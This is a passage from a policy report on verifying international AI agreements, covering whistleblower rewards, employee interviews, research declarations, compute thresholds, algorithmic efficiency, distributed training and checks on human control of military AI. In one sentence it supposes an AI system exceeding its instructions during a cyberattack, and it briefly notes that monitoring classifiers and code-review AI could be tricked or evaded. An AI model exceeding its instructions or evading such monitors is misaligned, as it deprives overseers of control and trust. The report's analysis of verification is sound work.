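The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, and in 2018 three whistleblowers together received $83 million for helping with the case. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and Baker and colleagues suggest adding asylum. To discourage invented accusations, the verifier could pay only for reports it had independently confirmed.

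An employee who reports a bank can rely on courts and a free press, but someone who reports a secret government project may be committing treason, and the state may be watching their home and computer. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that ordinary secure messaging would be enough. They propose that the host regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the host couldn't identify an informant by how long they stayed.

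The same meetings could serve as interviews. An employee who didn't know of anything illegal could still notice that a declaration was wrong. For example, a technician might read that a site had 5,000 chips and remember installing 8,000. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the relevant parts of a declaration on a guarded computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand to protect trade secrets. Employees could agree to lie, but they may find it hard to keep their story consistent over many separate interviews.

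The host would have a lot of influence over who came to interviews. Amazon's cloud business and TSMC each have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier couldn't interview everyone. It could look for relevant people in research papers and on social media, and test whether those who came had the knowledge their jobs required. These precautions work well for declared companies, but the staff of a secret site wouldn't be on any list. The verifier would have to hope that a builder, a supplier or a former colleague knew about the site.

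### How likely is it that someone reports?

Suppose 200 people know about a secret data center, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in any given year. If they decide independently:

Chance of at least one report in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63 percent

The chance of a report within three years would be 95 percent. This estimate depends on the figure of 0.5 percent, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.1 percent, the chance within one year would be only 18 percent.

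The assumption of independence is even weaker. The 200 people have the same employer, face the same punishments and may believe in the same cause. If one of them is too loyal or too frightened to talk, the others probably are too. The table holds the average at 0.5 percent per person and varies only how much the insiders have in common.

| Assumption | Chance of a report within one year | Within three years |
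|---|---|---|
| All insiders decide independently | 63 percent | 95 percent |
| In half of all secret projects nobody would ever talk, and in the rest each insider has a 1 percent chance per year | 43 percent | 50 percent |
| In nine out of ten projects nobody would ever talk, and in the rest each insider has a 5 percent chance per year | 10 percent | 10 percent |

Waiting longer helps a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the last. If nobody reported anything for three years, a verifier who assumed independence would be almost sure that no such project existed, while one who expected the third pattern would have learned very little.

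The Soviet case suggests that it is too optimistic to assume insiders decide independently whether to report. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, although many of them didn't know its real purpose. If just 1,000 had known, and each had independently had a 0.5 percent chance per year of telling the West, the chance of at least one report in the first year would have been 99 percent. Reward schemes and private interviews would make insiders' decisions more independent, because each person could speak without relying on colleagues, and this may be a better reason to have them than the financial incentive.

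### Intelligence agencies

Spies can look for evidence without the host's permission and without waiting for someone to come forward. They can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers. Baker and colleagues think national agencies should do this work rather than an international body, because the agencies have decades of experience and few states would let such a body spy on them.

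Intercepting a cluster's internet traffic may not reveal much because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, most of the distinctive communication in a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Human sources and stolen documents seem more promising, but the public evidence isn't enough to estimate how often agencies would succeed.

Other governments may also have trouble judging what an agency tells them, since it will want to protect its sources. An inspection of the site could settle the matter if the host allowed one. In an agreement that included both the United States and China, smaller states could take some comfort from each rival's strong interest in catching the other. This would be less reassuring if the two had reasons to overlook each other's violations.

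All evidence from people could become weaker as AI systems do more of the work. If a secret project needed only 20 people instead of 200, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent, even if each person decided independently whether to report. Baker and colleagues expect that data centers will still need people to build, maintain and manage them. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would be one more person who could report the violation.

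## Declaring research and applications

When a state declares its AI research or its military applications of AI, it has to describe what people are doing and why, and other governments have much less to check that description against than they do for a data center. Even a hidden data center has walls, a power line and neighbours. A research project may consist of one person's idea, a few hundred lines of code and a week of experiments on rented chips.

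States would still have a reason to want research declared. Better methods let a developer achieve the same capability with less computing, so they weaken any limit on chips or training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. A Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million on faster chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even a much smaller gap would matter to an agreement that limits computing.

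It is often unclear which projects belong in a declaration. Suppose a university team finds a way to train medical imaging models with half the usual data. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows research on medical diagnosis but restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, and the team's method may work for both. A state could omit the project in good faith, or describe a forbidden project as medical to hide it. The draft would set up an office, with a representative from each party, to define which research is restricted and update the definitions as methods change. That would help, but until the office had ruled on a borderline project, a verifier could hardly accuse a state of wrongly omitting it.

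Harack and colleagues describe the same problem with agreements to share research. The receiving state can often test whether a finding is true by repeating the experiment. But to show that it has shared everything, the sender would have to prove, for example, that a limited number of people do all research of that kind, that they work in known facilities, and that all their results go through a monitored channel. They concede that it might be impossible to know whether secret research had also taken place.

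### How little computing a new method needs

Research would be much easier to monitor if every useful experiment needed a large cluster. To see whether this is so, Barnett, who helped write the treaty draft, listed 36 pre-training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. For each method, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

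About half of the methods came from work on hardware no faster than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do all of that computation in 28 hours.

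Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computing, because they are more efficient ways to do the same calculation and a short test is enough to show they work. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for training large models across many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Eight H100s are half the number the treaty draft would allow outside monitored facilities, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the training compute that would require approval. A state could therefore file a complete and accurate declaration of its chips and training runs while its researchers developed methods like these on clusters too small to be included.

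The actual compute used was higher, since papers rarely report failed experiments. But even if researchers had nine failures for every success, and so needed 10^22 FLOP in total, eight H100s could do the work in about 36 days. Barnett's list also leaves out methods that companies keep secret and everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning.

Research may become easier to notice because it is using more compute. Among methods that needed a significant amount of compute, use grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median method in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be as fast as 1,000 H100s, which is far too large to stay off the register. Researchers also need bigger clusters to find out which ideas are worth keeping, since many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But these trends come from a period when chips were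 plentiful, and researchers would probably find ways to use less compute under a strict limit.

### Twenty-eight ways to check research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to get more confidence that a state is obeying limits on AI research, without deciding what the limits should be. The methods fall into four groups. The last column of the table is partly an inference from the paper.

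| Target | Methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, search warrants, sting operations | The verifier has to find the project first |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, registered research plans | The work can move somewhere else |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Undeclared chips escape |
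| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for models that can do AI research | It delays others but doesn't show what they are doing |

To find covert projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence, as with hidden data centers. The catalogue also lists search warrants, which an international judge could approve. Warrants could work fairly well once there is a suspect, because researchers tend to keep notes and records of their experiments. Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts.

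A high-risk organisation is relatively likely to do banned research, because it has the skills or because its permitted work is similar to what is banned. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. Such organisations would declare themselves and accept monitoring. Declaring organisations is probably the most practical form of research declaration, since a state can list its leading AI developers much more easily than every project inside them.

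Scher's first choice for these organisations is to have an AI system read all their code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations to the inspectors, so the company would keep most of its secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Re-execution shows which code ran, so it could help inspectors check whether the system had reviewed all of it. Scher gives no error rates. If a company made 10,000 code changes a week and the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, people would have to examine 100 innocent changes every week, and each examination could expose a secret.

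Resident auditors could notice things that never appear in code, such as a team that has stopped talking to its colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but they work for the US government. Under the treaty draft, the United States and China would supply the auditors, so a Chinese official could be stationed at OpenAI. The company would surely object, and the US government might too. A less intrusive option is for the company to keep records and hand some over on request, though Scher considers this weaker evidence.

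Organisations could also register their research plans for review before starting. This mainly prevents accidents, but it also makes violations harder to excuse. If inspectors find banned work, they can check the registered plans to see whether reviewers mistakenly approved it or the organisation bypassed review. Review is difficult because nobody can reliably predict what a project will lead to. Hospitals and universities already submit experiments on people for review. This can be slow, but Scher expects automation to make reviews of AI research much faster.

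The most promising idea may be to look for the results of secret research instead of the research itself. A covert team can invent a training method on a few hidden chips, but it will want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters should be monitored. Inspectors or their software would check the code of each large training run for undeclared methods. This wouldn't catch a team with a large hidden cluster, and it would require a list of known methods for comparison. Companies have unpublished methods, so they would probably have to disclose these at the start or have honest runs flagged as suspicious.

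Some of the other methods are cheap but weak. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that their organisation is doing no banned research, much as American executives certify their companies' accounts. Scher doesn't expect this to stop a highly competent adversary. Testing new models for unexplained gains in ability could reveal that somebody had found a better way to develop them, but inspectors would need access to the models, and the tests can't show where the gains came from.

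### How many people to watch

How much work this involves depends on how many researchers matter. The treaty draft gives a wide range:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
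| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by counting 2,708 names listed on reports about six leading models, then allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish such lists. The lowest estimate rests partly on a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who put the number of people worth trusting with a huge computing budget at under 150. In the 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

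If one inspector could interview 200 people a year, 25 inspectors could interview all 5,000 company staff annually. Interviewing all 70,000 conference attendees each year would take 350 inspectors, more than the IAEA had in 2021.

A legal ban would reduce the number of researchers, since most want an ordinary career. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The same reduction would leave 50 to 500 of 5,000 people, who could include some of the few hundred who matter most.

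### When AI systems do the research

These headcounts matter only as long as people do most of the research. AI companies are automating this work, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can replace the experts, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

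If each H100 could run ten copies of a model that does AI research, fifteen undeclared chips, one fewer than the draft's threshold, would support 150 copies working day and night. That is about the number of people Luan had in mind. The copies would need more chips for their experiments, but unlike human researchers, they would not reveal the project by confiding in colleagues or disappearing from conferences.

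A declaration that a cluster ran a chatbot throughout June could be true even if the chatbot spent the month designing a better training method. The declaring state would also need to report whether the model can do AI research, who has copies of its weights, and how much of its work was research. The people to watch would be those who control the models and the chips, including data center staff who know nothing about AI research.

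Scher suggests checking the content of this work by running classifiers on users' requests and the models' answers. Many AI companies already do this to detect other forbidden uses, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier checks everything would be much harder, and users could disguise their requests. Another option is to let chips run only approved models. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

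States could also try to prevent capable models from being built. In one of Scher's examples, code could make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors might be able to check the data with methods like those Choi and colleagues tested. A low score would be weaker evidence, as with other tests of what a model can do.

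Automation does have one advantage for verifiers, because an AI system needs a chip for every step of its research, whereas a person can work out an idea without one. If verifiers knew about every chip and could see what it was doing, they would know about the research that AI systems do. Scher also notes that constant monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant monitoring of people. But the search for hidden chips then matters even more, and Scher concludes that secret data centers are the hardest problem for research limits.

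### Surveillance and the freedom to do research

Scher warns that governments could use many of these methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm research that breaks no rule. The methods include software that monitors researchers' work devices, secure offices where phones are banned, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. A government could easily accuse a critic of secret AI research and use the agreement as an excuse to search the critic's home.

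The treaty draft would forbid funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research, so a lecturer could break the law by explaining a training method to students. Its notes suggest that states consider whether deliberately pursuing superintelligence at humanity's expense should count as a crime against humanity.

American law has precedents for restricting knowledge, but they aren't very reassuring. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapon design has been secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. The courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also controlled cryptography as a military technology. Cryptography now protects ordinary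 online payments, so a badly drawn restriction could hold back technology with important civilian uses.

Researchers have sometimes restricted their own work. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI companies may find it harder to agree on such limits because they compete for customers.

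An agreement that only requires openness could avoid much of the surveillance. Each state might list its leading research organisations, their technical staff numbers, the computing they set aside for experiments and the models they use for research. A verifier could check the computing fairly well and compare the staff numbers with published papers and job advertisements. It could do little to check research topics, so declarations should probably describe them only in general terms.

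### Applications in data centers

A chatbot with many millions of users needs thousands of chips, which the operator would already have to declare. Harack and colleagues suggest that the operator also file a plan for each large deployment. The plan would identify the model by its hash, list the chips, and state what kinds of request the operator allows and how much compute each user can use. Inspectors would then check randomly chosen exchanges against the plan, using hashed records as they would for a training run.

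Random checks could work well for confirming which model ran and roughly how much people used it, but less well for confirming what they used it for. The same answer about a weakness in a program can help one person repair it and another break in. Random checks would also miss most rare misuse, such as a single conversation in which somebody designed a weapon.

### Weapons and other mobile devices

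A drone or missile can carry its own computer and leave no record in any data center. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about checking AI-enabled weapons than about checking data centers, rating the prospects for weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

One reason is that the relevant feature may exist only in software. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same armed drone can attack on a person's command or on its own, depending on its program. Armies would be very reluctant to let inspectors read the program, and could quickly load another version after an inspection. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, but around 40 countries already have such drones and won't give them up soon.

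Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem under a 1987 treaty, when they had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a detector that picked up differences in the neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable test that experts would generally accept.

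Harack and colleagues consider four things a state could try to prove about a weapon:

- Its AI can't fire. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware, which could help an enemy design countermeasures. A remote computer could also send the firing command.
- Its onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. This requires much the same access to the design.
- It contains an approved AI model. The necessary hardware doesn't seem to exist yet, and armies update their software often.
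- Its past use followed the rules. This needs no speculative technology, but the records contain military secrets.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest regulating features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight and payload. These rules would be easier to check and would limit how much damage a weapon could do, but they would do little to control who decides to use it.

Altmann's proposal concerns past use. It builds on an idea that Mark Gubrud and Altmann published in 2013, and would work roughly as follows:

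1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator sees, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The weapon records its own actions, such as a missile launch, and when they happened.
3. The army keeps both recordings. The station and the weapon each compute a hash and store it with the time in a separate memory that inspectors can read.
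4. Right after the attack, the station sends its hash to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes during visits or over a secure connection.
6. Months later, they ask for the original recordings of some attacks, check them against the hashes and see whether a person was in control.

The hashes reveal nothing useful about the fighting, and they prevent the army from changing a recording afterwards. The equipment would add little cost, because armies already record remotely controlled attacks.

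A recording can show that an attack took place as described, but the army could still leave other attacks unrecorded. Altmann would look for other signs of autonomous attacks, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that would need an unrealistic number of operators. These signs could be hard to see during a war. Altmann also says that researchers still need to study ways of cheating and test the whole scheme, and that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack need a different procedure.

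### Human control as a test case

The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent reported after the November 2026 summit, is a useful test of what a state could declare. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions no limits on military systems. According to TechRadar, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still had to decide which actions count as major.

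In this form, the understanding is too vague to check. One army could have an officer approve a whole operation and let software choose every target. Another could require an officer to approve each strike. Both could say that a human was involved. To make the promise checkable, the two states would have to declare something more specific, such as the following:

| Possible declaration | Evidence that could support it | What it would leave open |
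|---|---|---|
| Which actions are major, and who must approve them | Written orders, training manuals, exercises that foreign officers observe | Whether commanders follow the rules in a war |
| Which weapons can attack without a person's approval | Photographs, base visits, demonstrations | Whether the army has changed the software since |
| That a named officer approved each major attack | Recordings sealed by hashes, witnesses | Unrecorded attacks, and how carefully the officer decided |

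A declaration of approval rules would be the easiest to write and reveal few technical secrets. It would be mostly a statement of intent, but it would give other governments a definite claim to compare with what they saw in exercises and wars. Recordings would be much stronger evidence of what happened. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

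Even a complete recording may not show whether a person made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody sets clear limits. Suppose an officer approves 120 targets in an hour. The recording would show an average of 30 seconds per target, but the two governments would first have to agree on whether that is enough time for a person to decide.

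States have struggled to agree on terms. The United States has criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" as vague and preferred "within a responsible human chain of command", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US agree on AI risks*. An unofficial US-China dialogue was still working on a shared glossary in October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

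Definitions that the Pentagon adopted in 2012 could be a starting point. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack a target only after an operator has selected and authorised it. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon doesn't need their approval to start one. A state could put each of its weapons into one of these categories or declare it fully autonomous. The declaration would then contain entries that could turn out to be false, though changing software would still be a problem.

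The promise is more precise for nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made similar commitments. But it found no agreed rules for AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle.

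A promise about nuclear weapons would also be harder to check than one about drones. Altmann's scheme relies on recordings of past attacks, and the aim with nuclear weapons is that no attack ever happens. Inspectors would have to examine the launch system itself, which is probably what a nuclear power would least want to show a rival. The scholar Sheena Greitens called any use of AI in nuclear command and control "really hard to verify" in an interview for the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*.

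### Proposals for military openness

Because strict checks are difficult, several proposals start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and cite a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues for leading countries to be more open with each other about military AI research. Altmann suggests exchanging photographs and dimensions of remotely controlled weapons, as European states do for tanks, and letting foreign observers attend exercises. A trusted intermediary could start collecting hashes of attack recordings before any treaty exists. If an army were then accused of an autonomous attack, it could release its recording, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it.

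The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes related ideas that American and Chinese experts published in September 2026. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of human control that would keep the two countries from using the same words for different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. That rule would be particularly hard to check because the victim may be unable to tell whether a person ordered the attack or an AI system exceeded its instructions.

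The United States and China have shown limited interest in wider commitments. Both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now, the South China Morning Post reported. He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define.

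On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for a month earlier. The experts could still include in the instrument a duty to keep sealed recordings of attacks. If armies started keeping these recordings only after states had agreed on how to inspect them, there would be no reliable evidence about earlier attacks.

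## What true and complete declarations would still miss

Even if every declaration were accurate and nobody were hiding a cluster above the threshold, governments would still know little about smaller clusters, gaming computers, countries that never joined and copies of existing models. How much this matters depends mostly on whether dangerous AI needs a large amount of compute.

### Less compute for the same result

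Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so a result that takes a large cluster this year may take a small one later:

Chips needed after *t* years = chips needed today ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^*t*

A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s. If efficiency triples every year, about 12 H100s (1,000 ÷ 81) could get the same result in the same time four years from now. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires registration only above 16 H100s, so a complete declaration would leave this cluster out.

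The tripling comes from a 2024 study of language models released up to 2023. Scher and Thiergart used it to argue that monitoring has to cover more compute over time, or a lot from the start. Later estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed and gets 1.6× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into one of about 2.5×, but gives half the weight to the price of running finished models.

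*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of such estimates, gives a best guess of 10× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures, 16× or 60× a year depending on how it combines the data, and forecasts about 20× for the following year.

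| Source | Yearly gain | Range | Time until 16 H100s can do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Not given | 8.8 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 4.5 years |
| The 2024 study | 3× | 1.5–64× | 3.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 1.8 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 1.4 years |

For an agreement, 10× a year is probably the best single figure. A verifier needs to know how quickly other developers can catch up with something a leading developer has already done, and they can use better data as well as better algorithms. At that rate, the number of chips needed falls from 1,000 to ten in two years instead of four.

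Small clusters would probably benefit less than this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain between them, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with how similar their designs are. Some of the measured progress may also be available only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, someone with 12 chips would gain less from each new method than someone with 12,000. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any run that an agreement would cover.

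On the other hand, the example gives the small cluster only 29 days. In a year, 15 H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Efficiency would have to improve only about fivefold for that to achieve what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today. This would take about nine months if efficiency improves 10× a year, or a year and a half at 3×.

### Lower thresholds, less research or fewer chips

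States could lower the threshold as methods improve, but only for a short time. If methods improve 10× a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip after about 14 months to keep covering the same capability. At 3× a year, this would take two and a half years. Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.3× a year in computing per dollar, so a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $175,000 four years later, and many more organisations could own one.

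Koopmanschap and Barten think that some checks, unlike the search for hidden sites, would still work as the threshold fell. Inspectors monitor declared chips one by one and can follow new ones from the factory in the same way, so these checks would only become more expensive. Controls on chip factories would eventually weaken, because simpler chips would be enough for a violation and a secret factory could make those more easily.

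Governments could instead restrict the research that makes AI more efficient, although much of it needs little compute and the monitoring could be very intrusive. One reason to try comes from Tadepalli's model, in which AI systems that do AI research can set off self-sustaining acceleration only if they take over more research tasks and become cheaper to run, both quickly enough. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. At the central estimate, reducing the efficiency gained from each doubling of research by about 6 percent would prevent it.

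However, at the upper end of Tadepalli's range, the reduction would have to be about 60 percent. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. Even if such a limit prevented runaway acceleration, ordinary progress would continue to make the thresholds less effective.

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. They believe a complete halt is feasible, since so few companies make the chips and the machines for making them. A halt would also deprive hospitals, weather services and everyone else of new AI chips. A cap would slow the growth of large clusters, but the world already had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a project that needs only 12 could still get them.

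### Training across many small sites

A state could also declare every large cluster while somebody trains a model on hundreds of small ones. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, which is slow over ordinary internet connections. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over the internet by the simplest method would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, but newer methods exchange much less data.

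*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest collaborative run of this kind at the time of its release in March. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates only occasionally and compressed them more than 146-fold. At six operations per weight and token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 and a seventieth of the earlier example run of 3.5 × 10^25. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges the model good by the standards of 2023 or 2024 but a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

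The run is better evidence that training over the internet works than that it can avoid registration. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so the treaty draft would have required each participant to register.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which runs across several clusters, from decentralised training, which runs on computers that volunteers contribute. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down. A company that trains across ten of its own sites can declare the run, but a group of volunteers in thirty countries may have no one responsible for declaring it.

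MIRI found a weakness of this kind in its own treaty draft in April 2026. The draft counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster, but an inspector who found a single small site would have trouble showing that it belonged to a larger network, and the owner could deny it. MIRI therefore proposed a second limit, which would require states to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

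MIRI's simulations suggest that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training an advanced model and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the exact figures are uncertain. In its later full analysis, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), MIRI accepts that recent methods could allow training at the scale of leading models without a large data center.

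The memory limit would also apply to some harmless owners. Nvidia's H200 calculates no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a university with ten H200s would have to register them even though they were well below the speed limit.

Harack and colleagues tried to design verification that would still work in a world like this. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI in secret and that a treaty may have to regulate those uses in detail. They also make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology: that developers can train large models across many sites with very little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly and greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do.

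The assumption about algorithms looks realistic if the higher efficiency estimates are right. The assumption about scattered training has been only partly tested, because the Covenant run was much smaller than leading developers' runs. Planning for scattered training is expensive because inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. By the 2023 estimate cited earlier, they could have to cover 10,000 to 30,000 sites instead of about a thousand.

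### Consumer hardware

Most proposals cover only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors, and say others will have to find out whether these could be used for violations.

*Agora* (2026), by Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day run in which volunteers trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. They used 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards and home-grade internet connections, and participants joined and left throughout. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 19 H100s could have done in the same time.

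At that rate, reaching 10^24 FLOP in 40 days would take about 13,000 computers, and the example run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 450,000. A volunteer project of that size would have to recruit in public, so other governments would probably hear of it. A state could buy the computers itself, but using AI chips would usually be easier.

The design creates another problem for declarations. Each participant in the Pluralis run held only part of the model's weights, so no single participant could give evaluators the whole model to test.

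Of the eight proposals, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on chips not made for AI. A register of graphics cards would go much further, requiring reports from millions of households that use them only for games. Requiring the organiser of a large public training run to declare it seems more proportionate, but a government could enforce this only against organisers it can identify.

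### States outside the agreement

Declarations cover only the states that have agreed to make them. If a country outside the agreement rented out 10,000 H100s, a customer could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP there in three days. Member states could order their companies to report the compute they rent abroad, but inspectors would have no right to check those reports on site.

Which countries join matters less while a few countries control most of the chips and American law can reach the many data centers that American companies run abroad. Members could also stop supplying countries that don't join. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime whose members would normally refuse to transfer chips or chip-making equipment to those countries, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict their access to cloud computing. But members would lose sales, and the excluded countries would have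 a strong reason to build their own chip industries, which nobody could inspect.

The alternative is to make membership attractive, for instance by offering access to shared computing. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses those resources. Giving chips away is riskier, since the recipient may later use them against the giver's interests. Each new member would also add sites to inspect and another government to bargain with.

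### Models that already exist

Registers of chips and training runs don't show who has copies of finished models, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has released. The Covenant model, for example, is free to download. At two bytes per weight it takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, and two H100s have enough memory to run it.

Others can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation helps people catch up, but it doesn't let them surpass the best existing model with the same compute. Oversight of the largest developers therefore limits what everyone else can copy.

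An agreement could require developers to protect their models' weights against theft and to test a model before releasing its weights. But a ban on releasing the weights of capable models would hurt researchers and small companies that can't afford to train their own, and would not affect the copies already in circulation.

### Small deployments and the time to prepare

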